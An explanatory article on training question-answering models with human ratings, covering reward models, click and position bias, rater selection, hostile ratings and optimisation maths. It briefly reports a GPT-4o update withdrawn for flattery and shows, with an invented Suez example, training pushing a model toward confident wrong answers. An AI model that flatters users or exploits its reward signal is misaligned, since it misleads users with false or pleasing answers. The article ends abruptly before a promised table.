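# Training Question-Answering Models on Human Ratings, and the Limits of Crowd Ratings as a Source of Value

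## What is rated and how a rating becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, such as a chatbot or question-answering system, on people's judgements of its output. People rate some of the system's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the system is then trained to give answers with higher predicted ratings. A rating is any recorded reaction from a person (the rater) that someone treats as a judgement of an answer, such as a click, a thumbs-up, an emoji, a score out of five, or a choice between two answers.

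The answers come from language models, which generate text by predicting which words are most likely to come next. A model learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, in a first stage of training called pre-training. But likely words may not make a good answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that a model fresh from pre-training tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give another example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, a pre-trained OpenAI model, what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The model's answer was that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the ball in.

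Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A system acts and receives a number as its reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more probable. The system's policy determines which action it takes in each situation. An action is a move for a chess program and the text of an answer for a question-answering model, so the question-answering model's policy is the language model itself. In a game, the result determines the reward. Answers to questions have no built-in reward, so developers build a separate reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single score estimating how people would rate that answer.

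### The four steps, with an example

Suppose someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened. Answer A is a long, confident paragraph with details about the engineering, and it gives the year as 1859, when digging began. Answer B is one line saying the year was probably 1869 but is worth checking. B is right, but 60% of the people who compare the two prefer A. Both answers and the 60% figure are made up.

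The process begins when the model being trained produces an answer and someone sees it. In a consumer chatbot, the person who asked the question sees the answer. For InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later assistants, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts (the texts a model responds to) from customers trying out OpenAI's models and showed the answers to about 40 contractors.

People then rate the answers. A user might press the thumbs-up under answer A and never see answer B. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A comparison is a rating of which of two answers to the same question is better, so a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert stresses that the preferred answer is only better than the others on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. When several people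 rate the same pair, the developers have to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues mostly collected one verdict per comparison. A developer who did that with the Suez question would get one contractor's choice of A or B and would not see the 60–40 split.

In the third step the developers fit the reward model, adjusting it so that its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The data contain the questions, answers and choices, but not the date the canal opened. If most raters chose A, the fit pushes A's score above B's whether or not A gives the right date, and it tends to raise the scores of other answers that resemble A. In a test that split the InstructGPT contractors into groups, reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for the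 others. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor's choice would have.

Finally, the policy answers a fresh batch of questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Nobody rates these answers, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. A policy trained on many comparisons like the Suez one would drift towards long, confident paragraphs, whether or not the dates in them were right.

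A reward model is placed between the raters and the policy because reinforcement learning uses more feedback than people can give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with video games and simulated robots that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than any person could judge. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, the reward model supplied the rest, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The rating, the fitting of the reward model and the training of the policy all ran at once, so new comparisons kept correcting the reward model as the policy changed. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weak spots. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, adjust the policy directly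 from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coyne argues that almost all the questions about what raters contribute also apply to these methods.

### Why train on ratings

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The same problem arises outside language. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where any simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will probably produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but ruins the egg. Researchers do have formulas for some kinds of text, such as BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality. But Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, class BLEU among measures that are poor proxies for real performance and give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

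People can often recognise what they cannot specify or produce. A reader who could not write a clear explanation of inflation may still tell a clear one from a muddled one. Leike and colleagues explicitly base the whole approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They also note that when there are few possible answers, as with yes or no, judging an answer is as hard as giving it. This exception matters a good deal for factual questions. A bare "1859" or "1869" is close to that case, since a rater who does not know the date has no basis for judging the answer. They argue that the assumption holds again when the answer comes with an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than constructing one. Answer A contains plenty of explanation, but that helps only if the rater checks it.

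Ratings from users of a popular product are also plentiful and cost the company almost nothing. Meta's chatbot users attach a heart emoji to only about one message in a thousand, yet the company assembled a million training examples based on those reactions. By contrast, Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect ratings from hired people costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and counts a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one.

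Before today's assistants existed, search engines were already treating people's reactions as judgements, taking clicks on results as a sign of which pages were useful. In 2017 university teams competed for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest to build a bot that could chat with the public through Amazon's voice assistant. *Conversational AI* (2018), an overview of the contest, describes how teams such as Alana and MILABOT used users' ratings to train the component that chose among candidate replies. In MILABOT, 22 separate models proposed replies and this component, called the policy, picked one, according to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018). OpenAI then took reward models fitted to comparisons, previously used for games, and applied them to text, first for short continuations and summaries, later for WebGPT, which searched the web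 to answer questions, and in 2022 for the general-purpose InstructGPT. More recently companies have turned to their products' users for ratings, sometimes with bad results. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. *WildReward* (2026) dispenses with rating buttons and derives a rating from the user's next message, so that an enthusiastic follow-up question counts in the answer's favour. AI models now do part of the rating as well, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest systems is unknown.

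### Users and paid raters

A user rates answers to her own questions, without pay or instructions. She knows what she meant and whether the answer helped her. But if the question was factual, she probably didn't know the answer when she asked.

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, usually under written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues chose most of theirs with a screening test, trained them and answered their queries in a shared chat room. They concede that a contractor who reads only the prompt may mistake what the customer wanted. Ratings also depend on the employer's instructions. The InstructGPT instructions favoured admitting uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the finished model hedged so much. On the pumpkin question, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately what would happen, although the pumpkin would very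 likely explode. The instructions also put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, so the same contractor could have good reason to rate the same answer differently at the two stages.

The two groups also often rate different things. For MILABOT, Serban and colleagues paid crowd workers to score individual replies for appropriateness, and collected almost 200,000 scores. The bot's users gave each conversation a single score from 1 to 5, over about 5,000 conversations. With the users' scores, the developers have to work out which replies in a conversation were responsible for the score.

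Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained Meta's models on the heart emojis, argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users should count for more than paid raters. In their view, paid raters' judgements reflect preferences that researchers have defined, and such guidelines miss real users' goals and circumstances. Their own observations give some reason for caution, because the hearts clustered in emotional chats with the AI, recommendations and help with personal writing, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. A heart under answer A would show that somebody was pleased, but it would be little help in checking the date. Han and colleagues present the hearts as a practical proxy and do not claim to measure true satisfaction. They also kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which they fitted to paid raters' judgements.

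### Evidence of quality or definition of quality

Ratings can be evidence that an answer is good, or they can define what a good answer is. If they are evidence, an answer has merits and faults of its own that raters can misjudge, as 60% of the raters did in the Suez example. If they are the definition, the good answer is the one raters prefer, so A is the better answer in that example, and training that yields more answers like A has worked as intended.

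The four steps are the same in either case, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues write of using feedback "to define the task". That is reasonable for a backflip, where matching a person's idea of a backflip is more or less the whole task, but it is a poor description of asking when a canal opened, because the answer does not depend on what raters think. When OpenAI researchers applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who had trained it. High ratings from that pool show that the model fits the raters' judgements, but not whether those judgements "capture what we really care about".

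Coyne draws finer distinctions by asking why a developer should heed raters at all. Raters may apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, so the developers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about some independent matter. Or they may have a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public might, so that their verdict counts because of who they are. Authority comes closest to letting ratings define the good answer, but it is a weaker idea because an authoritative verdict can settle what a developer should do without being correct. Coyne thinks the right role depends on the question. Developers can largely decide a chatbot's tone themselves, but whether it should take a stance on a politically contested matter calls for authority. Factual accuracy calls for evidence, and Coyne's example is a medication dosage. The choice of role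 affects practical matters, including whom to hire. A developer who wants evidence about the Suez Canal should prefer a few historians to a representative sample of the population.

Ratings can be decent evidence of accuracy. On tasks that had to be answered only from a text supplied in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Some of this improvement may come from the example answers that contractors wrote for an earlier stage of training. Raters on these tasks could also check answers against the source text, which the Suez raters don't have.

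Both ways of reading a rating assume that it expresses something the rater thinks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this. It argues that standard practice assumes that each rater has a preference about the answer, that the rating task captures it, and that combining ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Survey research gives reason to doubt the first assumption. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people seemed to have no stable opinion on political questions, because the answers they gave to the same question at different times were so weakly related. The 2026 paper accepts that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but it includes routine factual answers among its examples of content that engages no real preference. Of the 60% who chose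 A, some may have believed the date, some may have liked the detail, and others may have had no view about either answer and clicked on one because the form required it.

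## How ratings are collected and which ones are missing

Most people who read an answer or a page of search results never rate it. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), wrote that search users are "only rarely willing to give explicit feedback", and he used their clicks on links instead. Companies have since started collecting other reactions, and they pay people for judgements that users don't supply, but each method misses something different.

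### Search clicks

A search engine's log records the query, the results in the order shown, and the links the user clicked. It doesn't record which results the user looked at. A click also doesn't show whether the page was useful, because people click after reading only a title and a short extract.

Joachims argued that a click can't be treated as a judgment that a page is relevant. His evidence came from LASER, an earlier search engine that ran three ranking methods of clearly different quality. The average rank of the clicked links was a little above 6 for all three. People seemed to click the most promising links listed, however good or bad the list was.

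A click on a search result suggests that the user preferred it to the links they passed over. Someone who reads down the list and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 probably prefers link 3 to link 2, and link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims trained a ranking on such preferences from 260 queries by about 20 people at the University of Dortmund. He then mixed its results with Google's on a single page, so that users couldn't tell which ranking a link came from. On 29 of 88 queries, people clicked on more of the trained ranking's links, and on 13 they clicked on more of Google's. The rest were ties or drew no clicks.

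*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) checked the assumption about reading order by tracking students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten set questions. The students mostly read from the top, and they had looked at link 2 before 83% of their clicks on link 3. Preferences inferred from skipped links agreed with a separate judge's preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time.

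The eye-tracking also showed what the researchers called trust bias. Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. The first result might have been better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students. On the swapped pages, when judges thought the first result was better, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When judges thought the second was better, students still clicked on the first alone 10 times and on the second alone 7 times. The numbers are small, but users seem to have trusted Google's order over their own reading of the extracts.

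### Correcting clicks for position

Higher-ranked results get more clicks regardless of their quality, largely because more people look at them. This effect is called position bias. In an invented example, 90% of users look at the first result and 9% of all users click on it, while 30% look at the third result and 6% of all users click on it. The first result gets more clicks, but only 10% of the people who look at it click on it (9 ÷ 90), compared with 20% for the third (6 ÷ 30), so the third is twice as appealing.

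Inverse propensity weighting makes this correction by counting each click as 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that a user looks at a result in that position. With 1,000 users, the 90 clicks at rank 1 count for 1.11 each and total 100. The 60 clicks at rank 3 count for 3.33 each and total 200. The extra weight accounts for users who would have clicked on the third result if they had looked at it.

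Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built the weights into the training of a ranking system. To score a proposed ranking, they go through the clicks in the log and add up

(rank of the clicked result in the proposed ranking) ÷ (propensity of its position in the old ranking).

The best ranking is the one with the lowest total, since it puts the results people wanted near the top. In the simplest case, people click on every relevant result they look at and on nothing else. A relevant result that users look at with probability p then adds its new rank divided by p to the total when they look, and nothing when they don't. On average it adds p × (rank ÷ p), which is its new rank, so its old position doesn't affect the average. Some stray clicks on irrelevant results don't change which ranking has the lowest total in the long run, as long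 as people are more likely to click on a relevant result they look at than on an irrelevant one.

Someone still has to estimate how often people look at each position, a rate called the propensity. One option is to assume a formula, such as (1/rank)^η from the 2020 paper *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*. A larger η means that attention falls faster with rank. With η = 1, users look at the tenth result a tenth as often as the first. Another option is to measure the propensities, as Joachims and colleagues did on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week they swapped the top result with one at a random rank between 1 and 21 and compared the same document's click rates in different positions. In the invented example, moving the first result down to rank 3 should cut its click rate from 9% to 3%.

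Collecting more clicks does not remove position bias. Joachims and colleagues showed this with simulated clicks on a Yahoo collection in which human judges had already marked the relevant results. A system that counted all clicks equally hardly improved as clicks were added, while one that weighted them came close to a system trained on the human judgements. The unweighted system did better only when clicks were scarce, because a few heavily weighted clicks could then skew the weighted system's results. On the live search engine, three weeks of weighted clicks produced a ranking that beat the hand-tuned one.

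The simple version of the correction assumes that once people look at a result, its rank no longer affects them, but the swapped Google pages suggest that it does. Joachims and colleagues say their model can be extended to cover this trust bias. The method also needs every relevant result to have some chance of being seen, since a result that nobody sees has no clicks to weight. Similarly, an answer that a chatbot never writes has no ratings to weight. Even a perfect correction would show only how attractive a link looks, so an extract with a tempting false claim would still score highly.

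### Search-quality raters

Google also pays people to judge its search results. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, reported more than 10,000 of them. In a typical task, Google takes a few hundred queries and shows raters two pages of results for each, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a proposed change. Raters judge how well each page meets the need behind the query and how trustworthy it is. For a carrot cake recipe, they might consider whether the instructions are clear and look up the author's cooking credentials.

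Google's search quality raters work from published guidelines and have to pass tests on them before they are hired. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the guidelines ran to 182 pages and included examples for rating AI Overviews, Google's AI-written answers. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* describes an applicant who failed at the first attempt and spent about two weeks studying and taking tests before getting the job.

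Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments with raters in 2023. Google also ran 16,871 live experiments, or A/B tests, that year, giving a change to a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and comparing their behaviour with a control group's. Among other things, Google looks at what people click on, how long they take to click and how often they abandon a query.

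Google states that raters' scores "do not directly impact ranking". A poor score for a recipe site does not lower its position in the results. Sullivan explains that people could not rate hundreds of billions of changing pages, so Google uses the scores in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. The scores still affect rankings indirectly, because they help Google decide which changes to launch.

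The scores also seem to serve as training data. Marie Haynes' *What we know about Google's quality raters* quotes a line Google added to the guidelines in July 2022, which says ratings also help "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results". PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* lists quality-rater scores among the training data that Google must share with qualified competitors under the remedies a US judge set for its search monopoly in September 2025. Hobo Web's *How human quality raters are used*, an article on a search-marketing site, interprets the court's opinion as showing that Google trains its RankEmbed ranking models on rater scores and user logs together. If that is right, "not directly" is accurate about any single page but understates how much the scores matter overall.

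### Thumbs, emoji and side-by-side choices

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A click records that one person liked or disliked one answer, but not why, so a thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, rude, too long or a refusal. Developers usually train on comparisons between answers, which these ratings don't provide. Lambert mentions one method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), that can use separate approvals and disapprovals instead. Emoji reactions are even vaguer, and a company that counts only hearts, as Meta did, learns nothing about disapproval.

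Some ratings compare two answers directly. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and visitors to the public site Arena vote on answers from two models. A vote doesn't show how much better the winner was, so some forms offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early form had eight points, with no midpoint for a tie, and the developers reduced the ratings to A or B before fitting the reward model. Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers with almost the same content, so a choice between them may express no real preference.

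The interface can influence ratings. Lambert notes that people may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly, although they also want fast answers, and that researchers have not studied such effects much. Some products train future models on users' choices, while others use them only to compare models.

### Reactions in the next message

Users also react in words, by thanking the chatbot, telling it that it is wrong or asking the same thing again. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations that had at least two exchanges and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained a reaction, and some contained several.

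| Reaction in the user's message | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | 9 |

To search the whole collection, the researchers gave these five definitions to a language model, Mixtral, and asked it to mark the matching passages. In the conversations they had read by hand, Mixtral marked 134 passages, and 58 of these (43%) were correct. Those 58 made up 58% of the passages the researchers had identified themselves. Mixtral often put correctly marked passages in the wrong category, though it never confused praise with complaint. When the researchers left out the definitions and asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched the ones found by hand.

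The method produced about 174,000 reactions across the full collection, with roughly 15 negative reactions for each positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't find the imbalance surprising, because correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical use.

They then trained three small models on about 8,400 examples that had drawn positive reactions. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. However, the original models had only been through pre-training, so training on any conversations might have improved them. To test this, they trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, that version beat the original 75% of the time, and the version trained on positive reactions beat it 78% of the time. With two other automatic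 judges, the difference was 4 and 6 points. The reactions seem to have helped, but most of the gain came from training on conversations of any kind. Adding complaints as examples of what to avoid brought a further 1 to 4 points.

This method misses everyone who leaves without replying. Only about a third of the million conversations went beyond one exchange. If an answer gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, a user who believes it and closes the window leaves no reaction to find, and neither does a user who notices the error and gives up.

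### Who rates and who stays silent

As another invented example, suppose 1,000 people see a false answer. 700 believe it, and 2% of them (14 people) press thumbs-up. The other 300 notice the error, and 1% of them (3 people) press thumbs-down. The log shows 17 ratings and an approval rate of 82%, with no record of the other 983 people. If a million people behaved the same way, the log would hold 17,000 ratings and the approval rate would still be 82%.

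Part of the distortion comes from selection, because the people who were fooled were twice as likely to press a button. Inverse propensity weighting could in principle correct this. Dividing the 14 approvals by 0.02 and the 3 disapprovals by 0.01 recovers the 700 users who were fooled and the 300 who weren't, and approval falls to 70%. Joachims and colleagues suggest a similar use for star ratings of films, where users choose what to rate. But the method requires propensities that depend only on things the developer can observe. Engineers can estimate them for search results by moving a result and measuring how its clicks change. Here the propensity depends on whether a user noticed the error, and engineers can't see which of the 983 silent users did. Even a perfect correction would still leave 70% of people approving of a false answer.

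The skew can also be in the opposite direction, as it was in the typed reactions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected. The same chatbot answers could therefore look good under one kind of rating and bad under another.

People who rate may also want different things from people who don't. Joachims's users in Dortmund were AI researchers and students, and the ranking trained on their clicks favoured CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, and pages with German addresses. That suited them but would have been a poor default for everyone else. A chatbot trained on user ratings could similarly come to favour the needs of its most active users, or of an age group or country that rates more than others.

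### Paid raters and users compared

Paying raters avoids most of the missing ratings, since a paid rater has to judge every answer they are given. But if 1,000 paid raters knew exactly as much as the 1,000 users in the example, 700 of them would still approve of the false answer. To rate more accurately than the users, they need to know more or spend time checking.

Paid raters usually have more time than users. Google's raters look into a source's reputation, which few users would do before clicking thumbs up or down. For subjects such as mathematics and programming, developers can hire skilled raters, but Lambert reports that they have to book them weeks ahead. Even skilled raters can misread an ambiguous query. One task in the eye-tracking study was to find the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. A rater who saw only the name would probably think of the basketball player. Google's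 *General Guidelines* (2025) tell raters to represent the people in their own locale. This helps them judge what most people mean by a query, but it helps less with what a particular person meant.

Paid ratings also go out of date, whereas users rate whichever version they are using. Developers want ratings of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers often throw away much of the early material while they and the supplier sort out the instructions, and he thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

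Users and paid raters also have different motives. A user wants help with a problem and rates answers only in passing, if at all, while a paid rater wants to keep the job and so has reason to follow the instructions even where they seem wrong. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular language models, and he considers the influence of their working conditions an open question. He also asks whether the person who asked a question should judge the answers, since people may favour answers that agree with them.

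### Hostile ratings

Some people rate to mislead the system. A website's owner can arrange fake clicks on its pages, and an organised group can vote down answers it dislikes. This takes little effort when few people rate. If 20 people pressed thumbs-up on the false answer above, its approval rate would rise from 82% to 92%. Twenty thumbs-down on an accurate answer with the same 17 ratings would cut its approval rate to 38%.

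Correcting for position can give fake clicks more weight. In the earlier search example, a fake click at rank 3 would count three times as much as one at rank 1. Hostile clicks may also distort the correction itself. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes an attempt to learn propensities from a real search engine's clicks. The learned values should have fallen steadily with rank, but they didn't. The researchers suspected several causes, including the way results were presented, invalid clicks and "vicious assault". They switched to fixed weights based on the click rate at each rank, from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. Fixed weights make training more stable, but they don't identify hostile clicks, which still count.

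## Fitting a reward model and training against it

Most reward models are language models with an added final layer that outputs a single number. To fit one, developers choose a loss function, which measures how badly the model's output matches a rating, and adjust the model to minimize the average loss over all the ratings. Which loss function they choose depends on whether raters gave scores, thumbs up or down, or comparisons. They then train the policy against the fitted model, which can turn small errors in the scores into large changes in the answers.

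### Scores

For scores, developers can use regression. The model predicts the score, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − actual score)²

If people give the same answer different scores, the prediction with the lowest total loss is their average.

MILABOT, a chatbot built for the 2017 Alexa Prize, is an early example. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) fitted a linear regression to predict the score, from 1 to 5, that a user would give at the end of a conversation. They had 4,340 scored conversations and used 3,255 for fitting and 1,085 for testing. Because they had so little data, they gave the regression only 23 features of each reply and its context, such as the reply's length, the length of the conversation so far, whether the user's last message sounded negative, and the label a paid rater would probably give the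 reply.

The reward model's average squared error on the test conversations was 0.96, only slightly better than the 0.99 from predicting the average score every time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Serban and colleagues blamed the small dataset and the many things besides the replies that affect a score, including speech-recognition errors, the user's mood and a single misunderstanding near the end. They also had to leave out users who gave no score, who were probably less satisfied.

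They then used the regression to train the policy that chose MILABOT's replies. A policy trained on paid raters' labels had an estimated user score of 2.06, which fell to 0.94 after further training against the regression. Another policy learned directly from users' scores, by making replies from well-rated conversations more likely, and its estimate was 2.45. A policy trained the same way on the regression's predictions instead of the actual scores had an estimate of 1.29. All four estimates come from recorded conversations, and Serban and colleagues warn that the method is biased in favor of the policy that learned directly from the scores. Still, using the regression lowered the estimate in both cases, which suggests that a reward model can predict scores better than always guessing the average and still be a bad training target.

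### Thumbs

A thumb has only two values, so developers can fit a classifier, a model that estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. The usual loss is cross-entropy. Lambert gives it for models that judge whether a solution to a problem is correct, and it works the same way for thumbs. If p is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, then

loss = −ln(p) for a thumbs-up

loss = −ln(1 − p) for a thumbs-down

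where ln is the natural logarithm. Confident mistakes are expensive. A prediction of 0.99 costs 4.6 if the user presses thumbs-down, while a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69 either way. If 60 out of 100 people approve of an answer, the average loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 0.98 at p = 0.9. The lowest point is at 0.6, so a well-fitted classifier gives the share of people who approve.

The classifier's final layer produces a score that can be any number, and the formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−score)) converts it to a probability, p. The score is therefore the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p).

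Some positive ratings are very rare. Meta's users attached a heart to about one message in a thousand, so a plain random sample would contain hardly any positive examples for training a classifier. Developers can include extra positive examples in the training data, which is called oversampling, but the classifier's probabilities are then too high.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the developer raises it to 10% in the training data. The true odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and the odds in the training data are 1 to 9. The training odds are 999 ÷ 9 = 111 times too high, so the correction is

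true odds = classifier's odds ÷ 111

An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 that an answer gets a heart. Dividing by 111 corrects the odds to 1 to 111, a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%.

The correction subtracts ln(111), or about 4.7, from every answer's score, which is a logarithm, so the order of the answers stays the same. The correction matters when a developer uses the probability itself as the reward or adds it to the output of another reward model. For example, outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.9% and 7.5%, which makes the second answer about eight times as likely as the first to get a heart, compared with about twice as likely under the raw outputs. The correction assumes that the developer picked both kinds of example at random, and it does not account for users who never react.

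### Comparisons

For comparisons, nearly all developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(score of A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−gap)]

where the gap is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

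The loss is −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). It is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Minimising the total loss finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data, because a second risks fitting the quirks of particular examples.

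In the Suez example, 60% of people prefer the long, wrong answer A to the short, correct answer B. The gap that fits these choices satisfies 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−gap)] = 0.6, which gives

gap = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405

in A's favour.

Only the gap between the two scores has meaning, because adding 10 to both wouldn't change the predicted choice. Raters also only compare answers to the same question, so their choices don't determine whether a good answer about canals should score higher than a good answer about cooking.

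The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, and the model predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. Real raters might split evenly between A and C if they judge that pair on different grounds, and then no set of scores fits all three results. Lambert describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

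### Random and systematic error

More ratings would make the estimated gap of 0.405 more precise. With 100 comparisons, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the developers could barely tell which answer people preferred. With 10,000 the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.45, and with a million from 0.401 to 0.410. The extra ratings only make it more certain that the wrong answer scores higher.

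Random errors, by contrast, shrink the gap between two answers. They don't reverse it unless more than half of the raters make them. Suppose everyone knows that B is better, but one person in five clicks the wrong button. B then wins 80% of the comparisons, a gap of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 in its favour, and more ratings make its lead clearer.

Scores out of five show the same thing. Each score can be split into three parts:

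score = quality of the answer + error that raters share + error of this rater alone

If the individual errors in n scores are independent, averaging the scores divides the typical size of those errors by √n. Individual errors that are typically one point shrink to about 0.1 in the average of 100 scores and 0.01 in the average of 10,000. An error of half a point shared by every score stays at half a point in both averages.

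Shared errors also carry over to questions nobody has rated, while isolated mistakes on thousands of different questions skew the ratings in different directions and mostly cancel out.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of a large amount of random error in the labels. In place of human raters, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) label 300,000 comparisons. They then drew a second set of labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of these differed from the first set. Smaller reward models fitted to the noisy labels still led to better answers as the number of comparisons grew, in much the same pattern as with the first set. The pattern was a little less regular, which the researchers attributed to needing more comparisons for the noise to average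 out. They drew every error independently, so the experiment did not test the effect of mistakes that raters share.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The policy generates n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but answering each question takes n times as much computing.

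Suppose the policy is equally likely to write A or B when asked about the Suez Canal. The reward model scores A higher, so the user sees B only if all n answers are B, and the chance of seeing A is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. This chance is 75% with two answers, 94% with four and 99.9% with ten. The size of the score gap makes no difference, so a 51% majority for A would have the same effect as a 99% majority, provided the reward model still scores A higher.

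Researchers measure how far a method moves the policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy might give, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its starting probability, and then average these logarithms over the new policy's answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, when no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence is

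KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because, once n is large, each doubling adds only about ln(2), or 0.7.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The developers look for the policy with the highest value of

average score − β × KL

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. Without the second term, the best policy would always give whichever answer had the highest score, however strange that answer was. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text it wrote to begin with, which is also the kind of text the raters judged.

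The best policy has a simple form, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(score/β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for one question add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, call it P*. Substituting it into the developers' objective and rearranging gives

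average score − β × KL = β × ln(Z) − β × (KL divergence of the policy from P*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy is P*, so P* gives the highest possible value. Adding a constant to every score multiplies Z and the numerator by the same factor, which leaves P* unchanged, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero.

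In the Suez example the odds of A against B are

starting odds × exp(0.405/β)

and exp(0.405) is 1.5, the 60–40 split written as odds. The table shows how often the trained policy would give the wrong answer.

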